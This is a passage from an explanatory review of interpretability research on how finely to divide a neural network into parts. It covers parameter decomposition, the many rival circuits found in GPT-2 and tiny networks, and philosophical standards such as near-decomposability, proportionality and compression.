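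It is less clear that attending to the previous token is a single function. The heads involved seem to copy somewhat different information from that position, though the evidence for this is weak. A functional analysis could treat the shared pair as one part that determines which position the heads attend to, and the heads as separate parts that determine what information is copied from it.

### Does the number of pieces settle itself?

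A larger SAE dictionary usually splits latents into narrower ones. VPD should not do this, because narrow versions of the same piece would interfere with each other whenever the masks left them in place, as the A and B pieces did. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. (This count used a different threshold from the count of 9,972.) In transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size.

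They also checked for splitting directly by comparing the directions that the parts write. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. Of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run, 2.7% had more than one close match in the largest run.

This is good evidence that dictionary size doesn't set the grain in VPD, but the grain still depends on how heavily researchers weight the penalties used in training. The penalty on causal importance doesn't favour separating two unrelated functions that fit in one rank-one piece, so the researchers added a second penalty for subcomponents that are important often. A subcomponent that is important on half of all tokens is penalised more than two combined that are important on a quarter each. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, giving the second penalty too little weight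 tends to produce fewer subcomponents with more unrelated roles, and giving the first too little makes too many subcomponents active at once.

Separate training runs also produce rather different pieces. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each direction in one run to the most similar direction in another. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the directions that subcomponents read and write, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one pieces it was 0.28. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81, but transcoders trained on the final output reached 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and consider agreement between runs less important than faithfulness to the mechanism.

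### Changing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent has a known role, editing it should change the network in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Most colons aren't part of emoticons, so they needed an edit that didn't apply to every colon. Several subcomponents in one MLP were important on the first character of an emoticon and almost nowhere else. They took one of these subcomponents and replaced the direction it writes with a direction that raises the score of "o".

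The edit worked, with some side effects on other predictions. For comparison, the researchers trained small additions to the same matrix, a standard technique called LoRA. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text near an emoticon but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, since they chose a task that seemed to have its own subcomponents. It is still useful evidence about function, because they predicted the result from what the subcomponent reads and writes.

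### Putting the pieces back together

A rank-one piece of one matrix is often smaller than a mechanism. The fact about the sky might involve several layers, and even within one matrix a function may need more than one direction. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to a toy transformer that finds an earlier copy of a marker and repeats the token after it. Each query and key matrix needed only one subcomponent, but carrying the identity of the token, one of 128 possibilities, took 11 subcomponents in one matrix, with about five used at a time. One would naturally treat these 11 as a single component that copies the token.

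Subcomponents therefore have to be grouped, or clustered, into full components. The 2025 paper on the stochastic method left this step implicit, because the right groups were obvious in toy networks. For their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues use the principle of minimum description length, by which the best description is the shortest. They look for the grouping with the lowest value of

cost = Σ *s*ᵢ(log₂ *k* + α*r*ᵢ)

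where *k* is the number of groups, *s*ᵢ is how often group *i* is important in a sample of text, and *r*ᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the number of bits it takes to specify one of the groups. The second is a charge for the size of the group, and α sets how high the charge is.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that log₂ *k* is 10. Two of them contain one subcomponent each, and each is important at 100 positions, 50 of which are the same. Kept apart, they have to be specified 200 times. As one group, they have to be specified 150 times, but the group is twice as large. (Merging them also lowers *k* by one, which hardly matters here.)

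| α | Cost when apart | Cost as one group | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 × 11 = 2,200 | 150 × 12 = 1,800 | One group |
| 5 | 200 × 15 = 3,000 | 150 × 20 = 3,000 | Equal |
| 10 | 200 × 20 = 4,000 | 150 × 30 = 4,500 | Apart |

Whether the network has one component here or two depends on α, which represents how much we mind large components compared with long lists of small ones. Nothing in the network fixes its value, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully. They rarely used the groups in their analyses, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. Their procedure also checks only whether subcomponents are important at the same position in the text, so it could miss a mechanism whose query and key operate at different positions.

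Parameter decomposition has therefore moved the choice of grain to the penalties and α. That is some progress, because these settings make a preference about explanations explicit, which a dictionary size does not. But the researchers say they have no reason to think their measures of simplicity are the best. They also suggest a future version could offer a sliding scale, from short descriptions with only the most important subcomponents to long ones that reproduce the model completely. In a footnote, they acknowledge that calling the components a network's true mechanisms presupposes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

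### Tests by other researchers

The main results for VPD concern one small model and come from the people who developed the method, most of whose core team works at Goodfire. There are few outside tests. Christensen and Smith, who had helped develop the stochastic method, applied that method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of these in the first MLP made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on other facts. They describe their evaluation as qualitative and warn that when a decomposition covers so little of what a model does, training can use the spare subcomponents to build computations that the original model never performed.

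Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) got a less favourable result in *Weights Read and Write Features*, when they tested VPD on single matrices from three larger models. They showed a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's pieces, which is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with pieces from the researchers' own method. VPD's pieces were also much more redundant. The tokens that activated any two of them had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the other method.

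Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, so the settings may explain part of the failure. They attribute the failure to VPD's reliance on the final output, which is many layers away from the matrix in a large model. Adding a term that compares outputs at the matrix improved VPD's results, though not to the level of their method.

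Their alternative links each piece of the weights to a feature in activation space that switches on and off with it. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition is right, as the A and B pieces illustrate, and that activations supply the missing constraint. By their definition, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. But their method again requires choosing a dictionary size. For the Gemma matrix, they chose 36,864 pieces in advance, with an average of 32 active at a time.

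## How far the explanation depends on grain and method

Every method for dividing a network requires the researcher to make choices, such as the dictionary size, the kind of ablation or the weight of a penalty. Several recent studies test how much these choices matter by keeping the network and the behaviour fixed and varying only the analysis. Most of them find many explanations of one behaviour, although these don't always conflict as much as they seem to.

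### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in two directions.

In one search, which started from the parts, the researchers ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "A and B". A set of labels was valid if the gates' values fitted the activations and each gate followed from the ones before it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

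In the other search, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tried two formulas for exclusive-or. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

Uniqueness therefore fails in four places:

- several circuits reproduce the behaviour
- one circuit has several valid interpretations
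- several algorithms match the same network
- one algorithm matches several different sets of neurons

One circuit can have conflicting interpretations. Suppose a circuit computes exclusive-or using two neurons that both have the activation A + B, which is 0, 1 or 2. Each neuron detects "A or B" if we count activations above 0.5 as true, and "A and B" if we set the threshold at 1.5. Exclusive-or depends on both of these values, so we can validly label either neuron "or" and the other "and". The two labelings conflict only because every label has to be true or false. If we let a neuron hold a number, there is just one description, in which both neurons hold A + B. Some of the 45,500 explanations may differ only because the search merged values in this way.

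Even so, the result is worrying, because single neurons and small groups of neurons were enough to produce it, without the unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

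Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, though still tiny compared with a language model, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could list the circuits only for its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could lead into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### Almost disjoint circuits in GPT-2

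Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but one can search for a second circuit that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 small, mainly on the task of choosing the right name. They searched the model's roughly 32,500 connections, each of which carries the output of one component to a later one. The search trains an adjustable mask for each connection, aiming to keep few connections, preserve the behaviour, and make the rest of the model fail without them. It sets removed connections to zero, so the circuit has to do the task alone. To find another circuit, they repeat the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

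| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the right name scores higher than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The circuits share 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Across nine benchmark tasks, the overlap between a pair of accurate circuits ranged from 4.1% to 11%.

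The penalty isn't the only cause of the instability. When Chen and colleagues ran the search without the penalty from 20 different random starting points, only 20 of the nearly 1,000 connections in each circuit appeared in every circuit. Another search method gave different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it considered the attention heads, and a third did so when they changed only the names in the sentences. But *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient-based methods produce highly stable circuits when the data are resampled.

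How much circuits can differ also depends on the behaviour they have to reproduce, because more circuits pass a less demanding test. With one search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Chen and colleagues prove that many circuits should exist under certain assumptions, chiefly that the connections' contributions roughly add up. Suppose 20 connections each add 1 to the score of the right name, and a total of 10 is enough for the model to choose it. Any ten connections then form a sufficient circuit, so there are 184,756 circuits of that size. But the network in this example has only one mechanism, which adds up all 20 contributions, and each of these circuits leaves out half of them.

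### Is there a common core?

Chen and colleagues conclude that one model contains several distinct mechanisms for the same task. They say the mechanisms are all active in ordinary runs, so they aren't backups that start working after an ablation. But circuits A and B can't be fully independent. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, but the model then does no better than guessing. Either B depends on the 96 shared connections, or connections outside both circuits interfere with it.

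Their other results suggest that the shared connections matter. In 20 runs with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and these 11 did the task alone with over 90% accuracy. The researchers then reduced them to three, which still scored 86.7%:

input → first MLP → values of one head in the eleventh layer → output

Without these three connections, the circuits' average accuracy fell to 52.3%, and the search found no circuit for the whole task that scored above 80%. So the circuits differ in most of their connections but seem to rely on the same few.

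Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not treating this core as essential. Removing any one of its connections from the whole model has almost no effect, although removing any two reduces accuracy to about 31%. When they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they also found accurate circuits for each group, and these circuits avoided the core entirely. Whether the core is essential therefore depends on how broadly one defines the task.

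The three connections also probably don't do the task in the model's usual way. Nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so the head can't attend selectively to one name. It is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the score of any name they attend to. The head may succeed here because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so attending equally to every word lowers the score of "John" more. That would amount to counting names, which is quite different from the method Wang and colleagues described.

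Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that a search that removes parts by setting them to zero may assemble a new solution from the network's parts instead of finding the one the network uses. They therefore replace activations with values from a contrasting sentence.

### What drops out at a finer grain

Haider and colleagues also let one search choose parts at several grains. They give a mask *m* to every attention block, MLP, attention head and neuron, and compute the output of each part as

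*m* × (activation for the original sentence) + (1 − *m*) × (activation for the contrasting sentence)

Training adjusts all the masks together. It rewards matching the model's predictions and choosing the right answer, and penalises every part that is kept. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1, and if a block's mask is 0, everything inside the block is removed too.

They tested this on GPT-2 with three tasks. The model had to choose the right name, choose a pronoun to fit a name such as "Evan", or complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts for each layer.

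| Task | MLPs kept, of 12 | Neurons removed from those MLPs | Heads kept, of 144 | Outputs removed from those heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 6 | 47% | 34 | 35% | 95.8% |
| Pronoun | 3 | 64% | 32 | 39% | 98.4% |
| Later year | 6 | 82% | 9 | 24% | 99.2% |

A researcher who stopped at whole MLPs would include many neurons that the task doesn't need. The grain also affects comparisons between tasks. Choosing a name and choosing a year look alike at the level of MLPs because each uses six, but choosing a name uses 9,735 neurons in those MLPs and choosing a year uses only 3,366.

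The choice of grain and method can change the general character of the explanation. Wang and colleagues explained the choice of name with 26 attention heads and left the MLPs alone. Haider and colleagues describe the same behaviour as dominated by MLPs, since several layers in their circuit have an MLP but no attention. These descriptions do not contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues never claimed that the MLPs were unnecessary, but they would give a reader very different impressions of how the model works.

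How much drops out depends partly on the method's penalty for keeping parts, which the researchers set separately for each task and model after a few trial runs. Smaller circuits can also match the model's predictions less closely in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. On the name task, the KL divergence from the model's predictions was 0.47 for their circuit and 0.17 for one that a coarser method found.

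Their circuits were much more stable than the ones Chen and colleagues found. Five runs on a Llama model with a billion parameters, starting from different masks, selected almost the same heads, possibly because there are far fewer heads than connections to choose from. But none of these runs had a penalty for reusing parts, so they don't show that a different circuit would fail.

### 15,840 versions of one analysis

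Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion if they used the same software with different reasonable settings. The question comes from the EU AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. The system was again GPT-2 small choosing the right name. Mahale varied seven things, using only options from published work:

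- the objective of the search
- the kind of ablation
- the contrasting sentences
- the measure of performance
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the form of the prompts
- the random seed

This gave 15,840 combinations that ran, called specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of these circuits into a short claim about its size and which layers it mostly uses. Two claims chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the 7,561 specifications, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

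Mahale repeated the comparison for coarser and finer claims. The last column of the table gives the highest possible rate of disagreement for that number of different claims.

| Grain of the claim | Content | Different claims | Pairs that disagree | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Layers | 3 | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Medium | Layers and size | 9 | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Fine | Layers, size and part of the input | 12 | 76.8% | 91.7% |

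Finer claims must disagree at least as often as coarser ones, because each adds detail to a coarser claim. Coarse claims also have fewer ways to differ. As a share of the highest possible rate, disagreement was 86%, 82% and 84%, so making the claims coarser hardly made them more reliable. In a second set of claims, written for people affected by a system's decisions, 39.5%, 66.0% and 67.4% of pairs disagreed.

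The most effective single change of this kind was using the same measure of performance throughout, which reduced the medium rate only to 59.4%. Circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, mattered more. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits under the same conditions. The discovered circuits therefore do carry information about the model, but more than a quarter of the pairs still gave different layers.

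Circuit size probably also explains much of the apparent contradiction between "early" and "late". All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which must be the one about early layers, since the only other claim common enough is about small circuits. A circuit of ten connections near the output and a circuit of 10,000 mostly in early layers could both be accurate, because late layers use the output of early layers and the two circuits would cover different amounts of the same process.

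The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Circuits rarely failed one of the four performance measures, so that measure accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the intended 25%. Mahale has planned a replication on a second model but hadn't run it when the paper appeared.

### Redundancy, noise or a difference of grain

Disagreements like these can have three causes. The network may be redundant, with several sets of parts each able to do the task. The method may be noisy, so that its choice of parts depends on irrelevant details. Or two accounts may describe a single mechanism at different grains. Low overlap between circuits is compatible with all three, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

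In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how models continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture of them. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. Circuits for different bands looked different, as if the models had specialised parts for rare and common words.

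Repeating the extraction showed that most of this was noise. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, hardly more than the 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The circuits were also interchangeable in use. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Interchange interventions worked almost equally well within and between bands, differing by at most 0.4 percentage points. A smaller replication on verb agreement also found different circuits that transferred well.

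Such a negative result is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for recall. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions under one rule, and parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

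Noise and redundancy often occur together. When either of two connections is enough, a search that removes one at a time removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Which connection it keeps therefore depends on the testing order, an irrelevant detail of the method.

To establish redundancy, researchers need to intervene on the whole model. They can ablate one set of parts and see whether the behaviour survives, then ablate the alternative set as well and see whether the behaviour fails. Running each circuit in isolation doesn't test for redundancy. Yavuz came closer by patching disjoint subsets of neurons into a model that was otherwise running normally.

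Mahale argues that his circuits can't be versions of one mechanism because they don't get the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of the examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This argument is weaker than it looks because accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. A circuit that scores 51% is barely better than guessing between two names, so it doesn't explain how the model does the task. Circuits that score 95% leave few errors to compare. The low kappa is good evidence that many reasonable settings produce circuits that don't work, which is a failure of the method rather than a sign of several mechanisms.

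If two accounts differ only in grain, merging or omitting parts of the fine one should produce the coarse one. Overlap is a poor test of this, because a circuit of ten connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1%. A better test is how much of the smaller circuit the larger one contains, and whether interventions on the two have matching effects.

The same core can also look nearly complete when tested at the grain of components and very incomplete at the grain of connections. Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and measured how well they did the task alone. Accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model. It rose to between 51% and 99% when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, as most studies do.

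Requiring a connection to appear in every circuit may also be too strict. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those that appeared in at least three conditions raised accuracy almost to the full circuit's level. A shrinking intersection, like the one Chen and colleagues found over 20 runs, is therefore weak evidence that the circuits share no mechanism. Makou and colleagues caution that they compared connections between whole components, so the models might still treat rare and common words differently at particular positions in the text or in features inside a component.

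## Arguments over whether there is one right grain

Better methods could remove the noise from comparisons like these, and interventions on a whole model can reveal redundancy. Even then, two accounts may both be accurate but divide the network differently. Philosophers have proposed standards for preferring one division to another, and researchers could use any that works to choose a grain.

### Strong ties within, weak ties between

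Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, proposed one such standard in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible, while those inside each subsystem are generally stronger. He draws two results from this, which *Complex systems* (2011) quotes. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. For example, a firm's sales department might work for a week without considering the warehouse, but over a year its sales depend on how much stock the warehouse sends out.

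To test the standard, suppose eight neurons form four pairs, and the pairs form two groups of four neurons each. Neurons interact with a strength of 100 within a pair, 10 between pairs in the same group, and 1 between groups.

| Division | Average strength within a part | Average strength between parts |
|---|---|---|
| The four pairs | 100 | 4 |
| The two groups | 40 | 1 |
| Four mixed pairs, each with a neuron from both groups | 1 | 20.5 |

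The standard excludes the mixed pairs, but both the real pairs and the groups pass. Near-decomposability can therefore rule out bad divisions but still leave a choice between a coarse and a fine one. If the strengths fell off gradually from one neuron to the next, there would be no obvious boundaries.

In a transformer, researchers also have to decide how to measure interaction. Every block can read what any earlier block wrote to the residual stream, so counting possible connections reveals few boundaries. Measured effects are more informative, but they depend on the inputs. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that the 1962 paper leaves out non-linear causes, which are a problem for its view. A tiny change can push a neuron past its ReLU threshold, so a weak connection may have a large effect.

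Simon expected evolved systems to be nearly decomposable because complex forms arise much more easily when there are stable intermediate forms. *The Architecture of Complexity* illustrates the advantage with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500, because one can solve the dials separately. This reason applies less clearly to neural networks. Like the clicks, training provides feedback, but it does so for every weight at once, so the network can improve without finishing any separate part first.

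### The pigeon and the scarlet target

Another standard is proportionality. The philosopher Stephen Yablo held that a cause should be just specific enough for its effect. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets of any shade is shown a scarlet one and pecks. We could say that the target's scarlet color caused the peck or that its red color did, but "red" seems the better explanation because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too.

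James Woodward turned this into a condition on interventions. Every change in the state of the cause should change the effect, and every alternative state of the effect should have a matching state of the cause. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* that the condition can't select a grain. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails, because changing the target from scarlet to crimson doesn't stop the pecking. But "scarlet or cyan" passes, because each colour goes with one of the two outcomes, just as in "red or not red".

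One repair is to require that the cause cover all the ways the effect could come about, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity. This excludes "scarlet or cyan", but it makes the cause too broad. If the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum, the cause would have to include those too.

| The cause and its alternative | Do the states match the outcomes? | Does it cover every way to get a peck? |
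|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, or not scarlet | No | No |
| Scarlet, or cyan | Yes | No |
| Red, or not red | Yes | No |
| Red, food, tickling or stimulation, or none of these | Yes | Yes |

Only the last cause is exhaustive, and no scientist would offer it as the explanation of why the pigeon pecked at a red target.

Activation patching has both problems. If a researcher copies an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the comparison is like scarlet against cyan. The component might carry the landmark's city, its country, or something else that differs between these two names. Using many pairs of landmarks would help distinguish these possibilities. At the other extreme, Yavuz found disjoint sets of neurons that could each flip the same answer. The exhaustive cause of a flipped answer would be "this set or that set or any other that works", which isn't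 a useful component.

Franklin-Hall also separates two ways in which explanations can differ in level. They can describe the same thing more or less coarsely, as "red" and "scarlet" do. They can also differ in whether they describe a system's internal workings, as when one explanation of a car's acceleration mentions only the accelerator pedal and another describes the engine. Proportionality applies only to the first kind of difference. For the second, more detail is always better under Woodward's theory, since an account of the engine also answers questions about what would happen if part of it broke.

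Proportionality could therefore help a researcher choose between one latent for base64 and three narrower ones, although that choice depends on which effect the researcher wants to explain. It would not help the researcher decide whether to explain how earlier layers produce the latents.

### The shortest account

A third standard is compression, which favours the shortest account that still describes the system accurately. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) develop this standard for neural networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They describe a model by a wiring diagram and the function each box computes. An interpretation is compositional if one can understand the whole from descriptions of the boxes and their arrangement. Each box's description must also match its observed behaviour.

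Dividing a system more finely gives simpler components but more connections between them. Suppose six judges sit on two panels of three, and an applicant passes if a majority of each panel votes yes. We can describe each kind of component with a table that has one entry for every combination of inputs, and score a division by adding 1 for each entry and 3 for each connection. Components of the same kind share one table.

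| Account | Table entries | Wires | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box with six inputs | 64 | 6 | 82 |
| A "majority" box for each panel, joined by "and" | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 | 36 |
| Nothing but two-input "and" and "or" boxes | 4 + 4 = 8 | 18 | 62 |

The middle account is the shortest for any penalty per wire between 0.4 and 26, which is a better result than the other two standards could give. The result isn't always this clear, since the clustering of parameter components gave answers that changed across ordinary values of its penalty.

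The cost in Gauderis and colleagues' theory has three terms:

length = wiring + functions of the boxes + difficulty of interpreting those functions

The first two terms depend on the model. The third depends on the reader, because a function that a mathematician recognises easily may mean nothing to a doctor. A division that shortens the first two terms improves the explanation only if it doesn't lengthen the third by a greater amount. Gauderis and colleagues prove that this condition holds whenever the code used to measure length gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret. This result is nearly true by definition, so the difficulty is finding such a code. They hope that successful models will often rely on regularities that people can understand, but their proofs don't depend on this.

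Compression also risks describing the task rather than the network. A network could produce the judges' decisions from memorised six-way combinations, and the two-panel account would still be the shortest description of its behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues guard against this by requiring an interpretation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does. However, they also allow a researcher to replace the original components with simpler ones, and in the relaxed version of that step only the final output has to stay approximately the same. The two exclusive-or networks would then be interchangeable. Compression is more useful for choosing between accounts that have already passed tests on the network's internal states. The paper is theoretical and leaves an automatic search for the best division to future work.

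### Quarter-neurons and atoms

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), Franklin-Hall makes a broader charge: theories of mechanism don't say where to divide a system or how far to zoom in. Her example is a nerve cell that releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation refers to receptors that open, sodium that flows in, and a wave of further channels opening along the cell. She contrasts it with two others:

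- The cell consists of four lengths, each a quarter of the distance from one end to the other. A change in the first causes a change in the second, and so on until the last one releases the signal.
- The cell consists of atoms, which interact according to physical laws until some of them leave at the far end.

Both explanations are true, and both describe organised parts that cause the result. Franklin-Hall says the first contains a carving error, because it uses the wrong parts, and the second contains a zooming error, because its parts are too small. A theory of mechanistic explanation should exclude both.

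She goes through Craver's requirements for a real component. Scientists should be able to detect it in several independent ways and manipulate it to change other things. It should exist under normal conditions and have a stable set of properties. Quarter-neurons meet all these requirements. An electron micrograph, for instance, shows how dense the cell is at each point, but not where one part ends and another begins. If we required the most stable properties, the components would be atoms, since proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity.

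Mutual manipulability doesn't rule out quarter-neurons either. Disabling one quarter of the cell stops the signal, stimulating that quarter can produce the signal, and the quarter changes when the cell receives a signal in the normal way. Quarter-neurons would also pass the matched experiments that Craver and colleagues later proposed, as long as the stimulation resembled normal activity. Similarly, someone could divide a 12-layer transformer into four blocks of three layers and show by patching that each block affects the output. The result would be correct but of little use for explaining how the model chooses a verb.

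One reply is that the right parts are the ones scientists in the field accept. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. The reply describes what scientists do without explaining why they do it. It is even weaker for neural networks, because researchers don't agree on the parts.

Other standards exclude some of her examples. Cummins's measures count against the quarter-neurons because each quarter's capacity, to pass on a change, is much the same as the whole cell's. Near-decomposability also counts against them, because matter interacts as strongly across an arbitrary cut as it does anywhere else. But neither is a good objection to atoms, which have very simple capacities and interact strongly within themselves.

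Mechanists often respond to the problem of atoms by saying that an explanation should go down only one level, to a mechanism's immediate components, which biologists can then explain separately. Franklin-Hall replies that "one level down" has no meaning until we know what counts as a component, and she asks why anyone should stop there. If dividing the cell into parts explains it better than treating it as a black box, dividing those parts should improve the explanation again. Someone who thinks the complete physical account is always best can say that textbooks leave out detail only because people couldn't follow the full account. Mechanists can answer by appealing to compression, because the finer explanation was longer in the example with the judges. But this answer works only if brevity is part of what makes an explanation good, not just a convenience for people with limited memories.

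### The case for joints

Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", an image that suggests one right decomposition. They don't set out a formal argument for this, but their review supplies the main steps of one:

1. A trained network gives good answers for inputs it has never received.
2. It can do this because it applies the same computation to many different inputs.
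3. It must therefore contain parts that it uses repeatedly.
4. Training, and not the researcher, determines what those parts are, and there is one set of them.

If all this is true, the right decomposition is the one that follows the reused parts.

Sharkey and colleagues call the claim about shared computation a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. Suppose a model has to match 10,000 nouns with the correct forms of 1,000 verbs. It could store an answer for each of the 10 million combinations. It could instead store whether each noun is singular or plural and the two forms of each verb, which takes only 11,000 entries. A network without the capacity for the first method has to share computation, but one with plenty of capacity may not. Spare capacity was also a likely cause of the many rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks.

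The shared parts may also be nothing like the ones a person would expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also mention a small transformer that learned to use a Fourier transform for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers understood this method only after the model had learned it. Such examples are reasons to look for a network's natural divisions instead of assuming them in advance, so they don't count against the argument.

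But reuse alone doesn't determine the grain. A detector for plural nouns helps with many sentences, a detector for "alumni" helps with a few, and a single multiplication is used in all of them. If the most reused parts are the right ones, we should decompose networks into multiplications, which explain nothing about a particular network.

The claim that there is only one set of parts has the least support. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition produced nearly the same number of pieces however many they allowed, but separate runs produced rather different pieces. Sharkey and colleagues think that theories of why networks generalise might reveal where networks naturally divide, but admit that none has yet produced objects that researchers can easily use for interpretation. Research on causation hasn't produced a standard set of components either.

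### Roles and fillers

The best recent evidence for reuse comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They start from a problem with representing a sentence as a sum of directions. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), the nouns add up to (1, 1) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the sum doesn't record who is chasing whom.

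Their solution, which dates from 1990, is to combine each item, or filler, with a vector for its position, or role. The tensor product of the two multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. Suppose the role of subject is (1, 0) and the role of object is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sums are now different:

```
 cats chase dogs      dogs chase cats
     | 1  0 |             | 0  1 |
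     | 0  1 |             | 1  0 |
```

The rows stand for cats and dogs, and the columns for subject and object. McCoy and colleagues ask whether ordinary networks represent structure in this way without anyone designing them to. They fit the formula

*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

to a network's activation vectors, where *f* is a filler, *r* is its role, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. Then they put the formula's output in place of the real activations and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

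They first tried this on networks that reverse lists of letters. The formula requires a hypothesis about the roles, so they tested five. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, each of ten trained networks still gave the correct output for at least 99.98% of lists. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly. Identifying each letter's position by its neighbours also did worse than counting from both ends, although it used 729 roles instead of 21, so a larger set of parts is no advantage if the parts are of the wrong kind.

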